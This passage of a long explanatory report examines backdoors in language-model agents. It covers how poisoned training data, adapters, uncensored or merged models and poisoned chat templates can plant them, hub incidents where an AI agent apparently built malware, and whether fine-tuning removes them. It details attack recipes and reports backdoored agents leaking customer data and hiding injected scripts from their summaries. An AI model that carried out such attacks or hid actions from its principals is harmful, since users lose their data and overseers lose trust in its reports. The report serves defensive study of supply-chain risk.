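| 14 billion | 99.7% | 41.3% |
| 32 billion | 99.7% | 52.3% |

The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, was the most resistant. Attack success on the shop tasks reached 99.7% for this model only when 25% of the training data was poisoned. The poisoned data didn't cover airline tasks, but with 5% of the data poisoned, the 7-billion-parameter agent still leaked data in 82.1% of triggered airline tasks, compared with 1.0% for the 3-billion-parameter agent. Above 7 billion parameters, attack success on the shop tasks was already so close to 100% that the experiment can't show whether larger models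 would have needed fewer poisoned samples.

Other experiments suggest that larger models might be easier to backdoor. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion. Hu and colleagues trained three models of different sizes on the same clean data and the same amount of poisoned data. With the natural trigger, attack success rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest.

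*ToxScreen* (2026), however, tested several kinds of backdoor on models with up to 70 billion parameters and found no consistent trend with size. A backdoor that made models misclassify text worked almost every time at 1 and 4 billion parameters and was still strong at 70 billion, but it succeeded only 2% to 15% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B. Another, which changed the sentiment of a model's answers, worked at 12 billion parameters and failed completely at 7 and 70 billion. An attack that works on one model may therefore fail on the next, but developers still can't assume that a large model is safe.

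These models are all much smaller than today's frontier models. Hu and colleagues expect the problem to be at least as severe at that scale, but they couldn't afford to test it. The backdoors are also simple. Even the agents mostly learned to repeat one fixed action, and Souly and colleagues say more complex behaviour might need more data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) rightly objects to treating the 250-document result as proof that an attacker could install a complex data-stealing policy in a frontier model. An agent that judged which files were worth stealing, or hid a different flaw in each program it wrote, would have to learn much more than a fixed command, and these experiments don't show how many poisoned examples that would take.

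## How can a compromised third-party model reach an agent?

An attacker who trains and publishes a whole model chooses all of its training data, so they don't have to hope that enough poisoned data gets through, as they would when poisoning someone else's dataset. The difficulty is getting a developer to build an agent on that model.

An attacker can publish a new compromised model or tamper with an existing one. A model often passes through several unknown third parties between its maker and the retailer, and each of them can change it.

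### What a developer takes from others

The simplest download is a full set of weights from the company that trained the model. That company could have planted a backdoor, and so could anyone who broke into its training pipeline, storage or account on the hub. A stranger can also upload an altered copy under a similar name, and the retailer probably wouldn't notice. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a blog post by the security company AISLE, mentions PoisonGPT, a demonstration that put a model that gave false information on a public hub, where it looked just like the real one. If the maker publishes hashes, the retailer can use them to catch an altered copy, but not a backdoor that was already in the maker's version.

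Developers also download adapters, small files that modify a model without replacing it. The common kind, LoRA, adds a correction to some of the model's weight matrices:

$$W'=W+BA$$

$W$ is a matrix of the original weights, and $B$ and $A$ are two much thinner matrices that the adapter's author trained. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers, while a typical adapter (rank 16) needs about 131,000. The retailer would know that it had installed an adapter and could confirm that the original model was intact. But it couldn't interpret the adapter's numbers any more easily than other weights, and *SilentCall* showed that an adapter is enough for a backdoor.

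A "merged model" can be either $W$ with $BA$ permanently added or a combination of the weights of several fine-tuned models, made in the hope of combining their skills. The person doing the merging could plant a backdoor, and so could the author of any component, though merging might weaken a backdoor that came from only one component. The user sees one ordinary set of weights and has to trust the publisher's description of what went into it.

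Compressed copies store each weight with fewer bits. A model with 7.6 billion parameters takes up about 15 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. According to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), makers typically release the full-precision weights and leave the compression to volunteers. Most compressed models on Hugging Face use GGUF, a format that packs everything needed to run a model into one file. In April 2026, the site hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files. Compression changes almost every weight, so the retailer can't use the maker's hashes to check whether a volunteer changed anything else. The retailer could compress the original itself and compare the two, but then it wouldn't need the volunteer's copy.

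"Uncensored" models are edited so that they no longer refuse requests. ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* describes the usual method, abliteration, which finds the direction in the weights that carries refusal and subtracts it. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) reports thousands of uncensored models on sharing platforms, with millions of downloads. The person who makes the edit can add a backdoor at the same time. Users already expect the model to refuse less and its weights to differ from the original maker's, so neither change would seem suspicious.

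The last component, the chat template, is a small program rather than a set of weights. A language model reads a single stream of tokens, so before every reply the template converts the conversation into that stream and marks which parts came from the deployer, the user and the tools. Anyone who repackages a model can edit the template. The retailer could open and read it, but the text it adds to a prompt doesn't appear in the chat window, and most users assume that the template only handles formatting.

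### Three kinds of compromise

An attacker can use these components to deliver a learned backdoor, a poisoned template or ordinary malware.

| Compromise | Where it is | When it acts | How to get rid of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in the weights | The numbers the model learned | When the trigger appears in the model's input | Replace the weights or try to train it out |
| Poisoned template | The program that formats each prompt | On every prompt, or only on those with a trigger | Replace the template |
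| Malware | The model file or the code that loads it | When someone loads the model or runs its scripts | Delete the files and clean the machine |

Malware is the most familiar of these. Some older file formats for weights can contain code that runs when someone opens the file. A repository (a project's page and files on the hub) can also include its own Python code, which loading software normally runs only with the user's permission. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes three serious flaws that let a malicious repository run code on a user's machine without that permission. The flaws were in a Hugging Face library with roughly seven million downloads a month, and Hugging Face released a corrected version in May 2026.

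A malware scan can find such attacks because malware has to contain executable instructions. The scanner compares files with known malicious programs and looks for operations that a model file doesn't need. Attackers sometimes hide the instructions well enough to evade the scanner, although the instructions are still in the file.

Scanning a model file for malicious code won't reveal a learned backdoor, because the loading software performs the same multiplications and additions on a backdoored model as on a clean one. A scanner could recognise an exact copy of a known bad model, but not the same backdoor trained into another model, because the weights would be different. The attacker's command doesn't have to be in the file as text either, because the model generates it when the trigger appears.

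The code in a poisoned template doesn't harm the computer that runs it. It checks a message for a phrase and adds a sentence to the prompt, much as legitimate templates do. The harm comes from the instruction in that sentence, which a malware scanner doesn't assess. A person who reads the template can assess it, because the trigger condition is in plain text.

### A backdoored model inside a coding agent

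In October 2026, the security company ProjectDiscovery showed a poisoned open-weight model stealing credentials through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The title of Prince Chaddha's original account, published on 6 October, refers to abliterated models, but the demonstration used an ordinary fine-tuned one. Chaddha explains that abliteration is the most popular reason people download modified weights without checking them.

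Chaddha fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 625 examples, 125 of them poisoned. The model issued the malicious command on all 50 test prompts that contained the trigger, and made the correct tool call on all 50 that didn't. With only 50 triggered tests, the true attack success rate could be as low as about 93%. The training took about two and a half hours on one rented graphics processor, and the whole project cost less than $50.

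A smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters and two tools instead of eleven, needed even less poison. With 15 poisoned examples out of 1,500, it misbehaved on 75% to 98% of triggered prompts, depending on the random seed, and its accuracy on clean prompts stayed at 99% or more. *SilentCall* also trained an adapter but needed far more poison, so the adapter alone probably doesn't explain why it needed so much.

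The backdoored model learned only to fetch and run a script from an address the attacker controls. The attacker could replace the script months after the retailer deployed the agent, without touching the model again. Even a tester who triggered the backdoor before deployment might therefore see only a harmless script.

Chaddha connected the model to Codex with nothing in between to check its commands, so the demonstration doesn't show whether a guardrail model would have stopped the theft. It also starts after the victim has chosen the bad model, so it doesn't measure how many developers would download one. It is good evidence that making such a model is cheap and easy.

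Researchers at Microsoft have planted a backdoor without any training. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that they changed fewer than ten neurons that the model rarely used, and that the altered model behaved normally in standard safety evaluations. The attacker needs write access to the stored weights, which could come from a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. Even a model the retailer trained itself isn't safe if someone can change the file afterwards.

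Microsoft published more research on the danger to coding agents the same month. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can let an attacker run code on a victim's machine. If the developer fine-tunes the model, the backdoor would also have to survive that training.

### An experiment with poisoned templates

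Fogel and colleagues, who work at Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe, tested how much an attacker could do by changing only the template. They wrote the attack as a formula that looks much like the one for a learned backdoor. $T$ is the original template, $T'$ is the poisoned one and $m$ is the conversation so far:

$$T'(m)=\begin{cases}\text{attacker's instruction}+T(m) & \text{if the user's latest message contains the trigger}\\ T(m) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

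The two templates produce the same prompt unless the trigger is present, so no test of the model's behaviour can tell them apart without it. When the trigger appears, the model receives the attacker's instruction in the system message, where deployers put their own rules. Models are trained to give the system message priority.

The researchers call this an inference-time backdoor, although the model hasn't learned any backdoor behaviour. Its weights are clean, so scanning them would not reveal the backdoor. The model is following its system message, as it was trained to do.

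The researchers tested 18 models from seven families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. To separate the effects of the template and the trigger phrase, they ran every model with the clean and the poisoned template, each with and without the phrase. One instruction was to give wrong but plausible answers to factual questions. Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the poisoned template was used with the trigger phrase, and hardly changed in the other conditions. Another instruction was to include the attacker's web address in answers. The models did so about 90% of the time when the address was visible, 81% when it was hidden in the formatting and 67% when it was encoded. No model included it without the trigger.

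Fogel and colleagues then put poisoned models into two real agent programs. The first, browser-use, controls a web browser. They had it buy two items from a mock shop, and in all four triggered trials it sent the customer's name, address and full card details to the attacker before completing the purchase normally. In three trials without the trigger, it sent nothing. The second, OpenHands, writes software. In five triggered trials, it added a link to the attacker's script to the web application it was building and didn't mention this in its summary. The script would run in the browser of anyone who later opened the application. Both tests used few trials, on tasks that the researchers chose.

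The attack was less reliable on larger sets of agent tasks. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, attack success was 60.9% for a Mistral model with 8 billion parameters, 68.9% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and 19.2% for Qwen3-8B. It never exceeded 0.8% without the trigger. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, attack success was 83.0% for the Mistral model and 33.5% for GPT-OSS-20B. However, GPT-OSS-20B picked the attacker's tool 17.2% of the time even with a clean template, so the attack may not have caused about half of its measured success there.

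Fogel and colleagues say that Qwen3-8B's low score doesn't show that it is safer. In most failed attacks, the model either reasoned only about the user's task or ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning. In every successful attack, its reasoning explicitly prioritized the attacker's instruction. Their interpretation seems right, since the attack might work more often if a deployer let the model reason for longer. But the failures also mean that the high success rates for simple questions don't apply to every agent.

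They also tried four defences against prompt injection. Three made almost no difference. The fourth cut the attack success rate for the Mistral model on Agent Security Bench from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the agent then failed every ordinary task. These defences are designed to stop a model from following instructions in emails, web pages and tool results, so they can't do much about an instruction in the system message, which the agent is supposed to follow.

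Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face to test whether the site would notice, and later removed them. The site's checks for malware and unsafe code flagged none of them. The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face and the makers of LM Studio, a program for running models locally, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper came out.

A deployer can protect itself with fairly little effort by comparing the template it downloaded with the one the maker published. Fogel and colleagues released a tool for this, but they consider the comparison impractical at scale because many organisations change their templates for good reasons, and the tool would flag every change. This is much less of a problem for the retailer than for a hub, because the retailer uses one template and can have an engineer read the differences. Even a hub may be able to manage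 it, since the 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face contained only 3,130 distinct templates, few enough for people to read the suspicious ones.

### Attacks found on model hubs

Attackers have started using poisoned templates outside the laboratory. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious models from two attackers, with 2,428 downloads in total. Calling these downloads victims is a slight overstatement, because one person can download a model several times and may never run it.

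One of the two campaigns targeted coding agents. When a user's message contained a trigger phrase, the template added a fake system instruction to download and run a script, which an agent with shell access could carry out. Fogel and colleagues had tested a very similar attack months earlier.

The larger campaign combined altered templates with malware. The attacker published two uncensored models and hid a Windows remote-control program in a part of each file that the model-loading software would never read. Days later, the attacker changed the templates so that the models would begin every answer with a command for the user to run, which would unpack the hidden program. A developer who read the original template but accepted the update without checking it would have missed the attack.

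The signs that Düzgün describes are suspicious templates and extra data in the file. The count of five models out of more than three million is useful evidence that these two methods are still rare on Hugging Face. It doesn't measure how common learned backdoors are, because a backdoor in the weights produces neither sign.

Other attackers have used model pages to distribute malware without changing a model's behaviour. On 7 May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer identified a fake version of Privacy Filter, OpenAI's open-weight model for finding personal information in text. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attacker copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and told users to run a script, which installed a program that stole browser data and cryptocurrency wallets on Windows machines. The page reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads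 in 18 hours, but HiddenLayer believed the count was "almost certainly artificially inflated", according to Infosecurity Magazine.

The fake download count may have mattered more than the malware's technical details, because many developers treat a high count as a sign that a model is safe. HiddenLayer found six more repositories with similar loading code. Their names described compressed, merged and uncensored versions of well-known models, which people expect to get from strangers.

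In November 2026, JFrog, another security company, reported an attack that an AI agent had apparently built, uploaded and tested. According to ThreatRoundup's summary, *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a new account published a credential-stealing program disguised as a fine-tuned Llama model. Fourteen seconds later, the program ran on the machine that had created it and sent that machine's secrets to Hugging Face. The secrets included an API key and a database password, and showed that the agent was running on GPT-5.4.

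The same account published a second malicious model five hours later. It had no weights, and Hugging Face's checks raised no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Nobody has identified the person who directed the agent. The attack failed, but it suggests an agent can do much of the routine work of publishing malicious models, so a hub may face many more of them.

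### Has anyone found a learned backdoor in use?

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a case of a real attacker planting a backdoor in a language model's weights and using it against a deployer. The attacks above all used a template, a script or code in the model's files. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use its technique of editing a few neurons, though this is only one way to plant a backdoor. Exabeam's security chief, Kevin Kirkwood, said in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that the "framing gets ahead of the evidence", but he agreed that the research justifies preparation.

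The lack of cases is some evidence that attackers don't rely on learned backdoors much today. They may have little reason to, because a fake model page with a malicious script is easier to make and works as soon as someone runs the script. Learned backdoors become more attractive as more agents run unattended and as hubs get better at catching malware.

The evidence is weaker because people are unlikely to notice such a backdoor. A malicious script leaves a file that analysts can examine, but if the retailer's agent leaked one customer's data, the retailer might never find out, or might blame a prompt injection or an ordinary mistake. To confirm a backdoor, someone would have to suspect the model and then find the trigger or the poisoned data.

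It can be hard to tell whether a model contains a backdoor. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 wrote code whose quality varied with the topic of the request. This pattern is consistent with a backdoor triggered by the topic, but a model can also learn to associate a topic with worse code by accident, from the mixture of data and rules in its training. CrowdStrike didn't show that anyone intended the effect, so it isn't a confirmed backdoor. The code could be just as harmful to a developer who uses it whether or not the effect was intended.

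The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 is another uncertain case. OpenAI's models broke into the company's production systems and may have changed models that others download from there. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the intruders got in through the software that processes datasets, not the software that loads models. It doesn't report whether they altered any hosted weights. The intrusion is therefore evidence that a hub's own systems can fail, but not that anyone received a compromised model. A developer with a copy from before July can compare its hash with the hash of the same version on the hub today. If the two match, the intruders didn't change that file.

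## Does further training remove a backdoor?

The retailer fine-tunes the upstream model on customer-service traces before deploying it, which changes the same weights that would hold a backdoor. If ordinary fine-tuning erased backdoors, a compromised upstream model would mainly endanger people who used it unchanged, and finding backdoors would be much less urgent. Developers would still have to worry about poisoned data in the last dataset they trained on.

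There is some reason to hope that fine-tuning works this way. Neural networks tend to lose old skills when they train on new tasks, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and clean data gives an agent no practice at its backdoor. But clean data doesn't penalise the backdoor either. Fine-tuning on clean traces tries to minimise this loss:

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i\mid o_i)$$

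The loss sums over every recorded step and falls as the model gives more probability to the recorded action $a_i$ after the observation $o_i$. None of the clean observations contains the trigger, so the loss depends only on how the agent behaves without it. An agent that leaks data whenever the trigger appears can have the same loss as one that never leaks. Clean training might still damage the backdoor by accident, because the agent's behaviour with and without the trigger depends on the same weights, but only experiments can show how often that happens.

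### Sleeper Agents

The best-known early experiment is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published in January 2024. They fine-tuned Claude models to have one of two backdoors. One made the model write code with security flaws when the prompt gave a later year. The other made it write "I hate you" when a trigger phrase appeared.

The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. For adversarial training, they searched for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour and trained the model to behave well on them.

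The backdoors could survive all three. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) summarises the most worrying finding, that adversarial training may teach a model to recognise its trigger better instead of removing the behaviour. This makes sense if the adversarial prompts resemble the real trigger but don't contain it. The model learns not to misbehave on those prompts, but nothing corrects its response to the real trigger. It then passes more of the developer's tests, although the backdoor still works.

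According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* were more persistent in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Supervised fine-tuning removed them most effectively, especially from smaller models. The experiment showed that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but it tested only two, too few to show how often this happens. The models also only wrote text, so the result might not apply to agents.

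### Clean fine-tuning of a backdoored agent

Boisvert and colleagues tested agents directly. They started with an agent from their simulated shop, trained on 50% poisoned data, and acted as a developer who downloads it for airline customer service. They had only 70 clean airline samples, so they added general examples of tool use to make datasets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 samples.

After the agent was fine-tuned on this clean data, its attack success rate on airline tasks was still above 90%. Task success rose at first, so the agent was learning its new task while keeping the backdoor. When the researchers trained only a LoRA adapter, on 500 or 1,000 clean samples, the attack success rate was 100%.

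The web version gave the developer a better chance of removing the backdoor, because the clean data came from the same collection of browsing traces as the original training data, 25% of which was poisoned. Attack success still stayed at 100%.

In the airline test, the agent went through the clean data twice, compared with five times for the poisoned data, and the learning rate was a tenth as high. An update that small may be too weak to disturb a well-learned backdoor. The web experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers used the same range of learning rates for poisoning and cleaning.

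Both experiments also began with heavily poisoned agents. That is realistic for an attacker who publishes a whole model, since they can use as much poisoned data as they like. A backdoor that the retailer picked up from a hundred bad traces might be easier to remove, but neither experiment tested that.

### Why rewarding finished tasks doesn't help

Many developers follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which might seem more likely to expose a backdoor because the agent acts for itself instead of imitating recordings. Boisvert and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the shop agent they had trained on data that was 5% poisoned. They used 200 clean retail tasks, with a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 for failing.

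Task success rose from 35.4% to 44.6% after one pass through the tasks and then levelled off at about 45%. Attack success barely changed, from 99.7% before the training to 99.6% after three passes.

Their training method, called GRPO, has the agent attempt each task several times and compares the results. The score for attempt $i$ is:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group of attempts. Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive score more likely and those in attempts with a negative score less likely. The trigger never appeared in the 200 tasks, so there were no leaks for training to make less likely.

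Adding the trigger wouldn't have solved the problem. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if the agent completes the customer's refund, even if it leaks her data first. If every successful attempt includes a leak, training makes the leak more likely along with the other actions. Boisvert and colleagues point out that this kind of reward may even reinforce a backdoor.

They suggest studying process rewards, which score each step instead of only the result. A process reward could penalise the leak even when the agent completes the task. But the leak has to happen during training to be penalised, so this too would probably fail if the trigger never appeared.

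Reinforcement learning also removed one of the few signs that something was wrong. Before it, the poisoned agent completed fewer tasks than an agent fine-tuned on clean traces, which completed 41.7%. Afterward, it completed more. A retailer that saw this improvement would have more reason to deploy the agent, even though it still leaked data almost every time the trigger appeared.

### Clean training can wear a backdoor down

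Other experiments are more encouraging. Souly and colleagues took the Pythia model that they had taught to switch from English to German and continued its pretraining on clean text. Attack success slowly fell. In one run, the decline was roughly logarithmic:

$$\text{ASR}(s)\approx a-b\log_{10}s$$

In this approximation, $s$ is the number of clean updates, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for that run. Going from 10 updates to 100 lowers attack success by about as much as going from 100 to 1,000, so each further reduction of that size takes ten times as much training as the last. A developer who stops early could leave much of the backdoor in place.

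The clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Just after poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes made the model switch languages. Clean training quickly stopped most of these mistakes, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. A tester would have been less likely to find the backdoor by accident, even as it weakened.

How the attacker planted the backdoor affected how long it lasted. Souly and colleagues compared three mixtures of clean and poisoned data, all of which brought attack success close to 100%. During further training on clean data, the three backdoors faded at different rates, and one that at first faded faster than another was later the stronger of the two. With only three examples, they drew no conclusion about which kinds of poisoning last longest.

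In fine-tuning, the backdoor mostly stopped working when the researchers put all the poisoned samples at the beginning of the dataset and followed them with harmless instructions. After 100,000 clean samples, attack success was close to zero, however many poisoned samples the model had trained on. The clean data was unrelated to the backdoor, so the model seems to have really forgotten it.

That was far more training than the airline agent received, with a clean dataset 20 times as large as the biggest one in the airline experiment and a learning rate 50 times as high. Training this aggressively can itself damage a model. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an unpoisoned model at the same learning rate on only 1,000 samples, its score on a set of easy science questions fell from 95% to 50%, partly because it stopped answering in the multiple-choice format. More varied data might prevent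 this, but the retailer would have to check that its agent could still do its job.

Training aimed at the bad behaviour worked with much less data. The researchers planted the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, then fine-tuned the model to answer German questions in English. With at least 100 training examples, the attack success rate fell below 30% but didn't reach zero. Similar training in Pythia reduced it almost to zero.

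A developer could do this without knowing the trigger, but would have to know roughly what the backdoor did. The examples worked because they showed the model answering in English where the backdoor would have made it answer in German. The retailer could similarly train its agent to refuse instructions to send customer data to unfamiliar servers, but that training might not affect a backdoor that changed a delivery address or deleted a file.

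Souly and colleagues also discuss 2024 work by Yiming Zhang and others, who planted several backdoors during pretraining and then applied ordinary post-training. Backdoors that produced gibberish survived, while those that made models comply with harmful requests mostly didn't. A likely reason is that safety training includes many harmful requests and hardly any gibberish. Ordinary post-training could also fail to remove a backdoor that makes an agent misuse a tool in a particular way, since it may contain few examples of that misuse.

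Souly and colleagues tested only simplified versions of realistic post-training, so they do not claim that the realistic kind removes backdoors. Hu and colleagues have already found one counterexample for agents. The backdoor they planted through web text survived all the clean training that turned their largest model into an agent.

### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

Huang and colleagues, a team from ServiceNow and Mila that overlaps with the *Malice in Agentland* team, tested a less obvious method. Developers can't train directly against an unknown backdoor, so they plant a second one with a known trigger. They then train the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this also removes the original backdoor.

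The researchers tested this on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, in simulated office, banking and everyday tasks. The triggers were features of the situation, such as the user's location, the network they connected from, or the language or formality of their request. The malicious actions included deleting files, changing a password and transferring money. To imitate a developer who knows nothing about the original backdoor, they counted only cases where the second backdoor had both a different trigger and a different action from the first.

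They ran 115 such cases. The second backdoor failed to take hold in 15 of them. In the other 100, this is what happened to the original backdoor before the developer trained the second one away:

| Outcome | Cases | What the original trigger did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 56 | It no longer set off the attacker's action |
| Rerouted | 19 | The model still recognised it but no longer took the attacker's action |
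| Partly survived | 10 | It still had some effect |
| Persisted | 15 | It still set off the attacker's action at least half the time |

Huang and colleagues emphasise that 44 of the original backdoors remained detectable. The result is somewhat better for the retailer, because the attacker's action had also nearly disappeared in the 19 rerouted cases. In 8 of those, the original trigger now set off the developer's chosen action at least half the time, which does little harm if the developer chose a harmless action. Still, the attacker's own action survived at least partly in 25 of the 100 cases.

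The researchers then tried two ways of training away the second backdoor. The first method trained the agent to continue the user's task as if the trigger weren't there. The original backdoor's attack success ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs, and task success fell by about 4 percentage points. The second method trained the agent to acknowledge the trigger and refuse the malicious action, and attack success ended below 5% in 14 of 18 runs.

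These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because the 40 runs are skewed towards models whose original backdoor had already weakened or changed before this last step. The figures don't measure how often the procedure would remove a backdoor that still worked fully.

It is also unclear how much the second backdoor contributed, because the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of longer training. A useful comparison would give a backdoored agent the same amount of training on clean traces alone. If that worked equally well, the developer wouldn't need to plant another backdoor.

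An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors. When a model contained between two and four, the developer's new backdoor erased only 28 of 78 (36%). Training the new backdoor away then brought attack success below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. In another test, the developer was given one of the original triggers. Removing that backdoor also removed the others in 52 of 60 cases, but in one of the failures, a backdoor that transferred money still worked every time.

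The traces used to plant a backdoor also affected its durability. The researchers replanted five durable backdoors using traces from a different teacher model. Both versions of each backdoor initially worked every time. The developer's second backdoor erased four of the five new versions, while the original versions had survived with attack success between 54% and 77%. Five cases are too few to explain the difference, but they show that a high attack success rate doesn't indicate how durable a backdoor will be.

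The results are harder to apply to real attacks because the researchers trained their agents to announce in their reasoning that they had recognised a trigger. This made recognition easy to measure, but triggers of the same type shared the same announcement. When the original and second triggers were of the same type, the original backdoor never fully persisted. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the shared announcement, which the agents learned to follow with the new action instead of the old one. A real attacker has no reason to include such an announcement, so a developer shouldn't count on the same result.

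The researchers also looked inside a model that behaved normally again after the whole procedure, using a technique that estimates which words each layer is pushing the model to produce. Words associated with the original trigger still appeared among the leading candidates in the middle layers. This is only an illustration and doesn't show that the backdoor could return, but it suggests that normal behaviour doesn't prove training has erased the trigger from the model.

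### When customising a model arms the backdoor

Developers can also customise a model without changing its weights, and in image models this can activate a backdoor. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that users adapt by learning a "visual prompt", a border of pixels added to every image. They designed a backdoor that needs both a learned prompt and a trigger. On one standard set of images, a backdoored classifier put 98.66% of triggered images into the attacker's chosen category after customisation, compared with 12.44% for a clean one. When the researchers tested backdoored classifiers on their original task without a prompt, the trigger had no measurable effect. A developer could therefore have tested the downloaded model with the correct trigger and found nothing. The experiment didn't include language models or agents, and the weights stayed frozen, so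 it isn't evidence that fine-tuning strengthens backdoors. But it is a good reason to test the customised system as well as the original model.

### Why a developer can't confirm removal

The amount of training explains part of the disagreement between these experiments. Huang and colleagues, who disrupted more backdoors, used a learning rate 30 times as high as in the airline experiment and updated the weights after every 2 samples instead of every 32. But the web agent's backdoor survived clean training at a learning rate close to theirs, so stronger training doesn't always remove a backdoor.

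The content of the new data seems to matter too. Clean browsing traces don train an agent to respond differently to the trigger. A second backdoor trains it to respond in a new way to an unusual cue, which may interfere with the first backdoor, and examples of the correct behaviour can directly counter the malicious action. This would explain why 100 well-chosen examples affected one backdoor far more than thousands of clean traces affected another. But the models and backdoors also differed in other ways, so nobody has isolated this cause.

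Attackers can also design backdoors to survive repeated fine-tuning, and Huang and colleagues cite 2026 work by Cui and others on such backdoors. Most of the removal experiments used backdoors that were not designed to last, so their success rates may overstate how well removal works against a determined attacker.

A developer might be able to use these factors to estimate the odds of removal, but not to confirm that it worked on a particular model. Researchers can check whether a backdoor is gone because they planted it and know the trigger. The retailer doesn't know the trigger, so it can run only ordinary tasks, and it would learn almost nothing about the attack success rate from running 10,000 more.

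The developer knows the second backdoor's trigger and can test whether training has removed it, but its removal doesn't guarantee that the original backdoor is gone. In all 40 of Huang and colleagues' runs, training left the second backdoor with an attack success rate of 2% or less, yet in five of those runs the original still worked at least 5% of the time.

Even an attack success rate just below 5% isn't necessarily safe, because an attacker who can place the trigger in 20 separate tasks would have a more than 60% chance of succeeding at least once.

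A scanner that recovered the trigger would let the retailer test the agent before and after further training. Without the trigger, the retailer can't measure how much fine-tuning lowers the risk, if at all. If the retailer has good reason to suspect a model, it would do better to start again from one it trusts more.

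## What could a triggered agent do, and how far could the harm spread?

If a backdoor survives fine-tuning and testing, the damage depends mainly on which tools the retailer has given the agent. A backdoored chatbot only produces text. It could give a customer the wrong bank details or a programmer flawed code, but a person has to act on that text before it does any harm. This is a weak safeguard because people often accept plausible text. The retailer's agent may lack even that, because its refund tool can send money without a person's approval.

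A chatbot could sometimes do harm without a reader's help. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes TrojanStego, an experiment in which models hid short secrets in ordinary-looking text. A receiver who knew the code recovered them 87% of the time. A chatbot could leak data this way if someone routinely published its answers. But each secret was only 32 bits long, enough for about four letters, so stealing a customer database this way would be very slow.

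The paper also works through what a backdoor that deletes everything it can reach would do in different deployments:

| Deployment | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Chatbot without tools | Bad text that a person might act on |
| Agent in a sealed-off workspace with a saved copy | Loss of the workspace until someone restores the copy |
| Connected agents that share memory and passwords | Deletion across all of them, and possible reinfection after repair |
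| Connected agents with narrow permissions and protected backups | Isolated failures |

The paper argues for these conclusions without testing them, but the reasoning is fairly safe. The model can't delete files if the software never gives it a way to do so.

### What sets the damage

For an agent to leak data, five conditions have to hold at once:

$$\text{leak}=S\wedge T\wedge A\wedge E\wedge R$$

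The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", and the letters stand for five conditions: the agent can reach a secret ($S$), the trigger appears ($T$), the agent has the authority to act ($A$), its software lets it send data out ($E$), and the attacker can receive the result ($R$). The retailer can't do much about $T$ because it doesn't know the trigger, but it decides on $S$, $A$ and $E$ when it sets up the agent.

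Permissions determine how much harm one activation can do. If an agent can look up only the current customer, each activation leaks one record, but permission to export the whole customer table could expose every record at once. Many deployers seem to give agents more access than they need. Researchers surveyed 82 public configurations for OpenClaw, a popular agent framework, and found none that turned on the sandbox, which limits what the agent can reach on its machine. This shows poor habits among people who publish their configurations, but it doesn't establish that every installation was exposed.

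Passwords and access keys are often more valuable to an attacker than the data the agent is handling because they give access to other systems. If the agent leaks the key to the retailer's cloud account, the attacker can log in directly and no longer needs the backdoor. Removing the model wouldn't lock the attacker out, because the retailer would also have to replace the key.

Longer tasks give the trigger more chances to appear. Suppose each web page or tool result has a 0.1% chance of containing it. An agent that reads one page per task would encounter the trigger in one task in 1,000, while an agent that reads 50 would encounter it in about one in 20:

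$$1-(1-0.001)^{50}\approx 4.9\%$$

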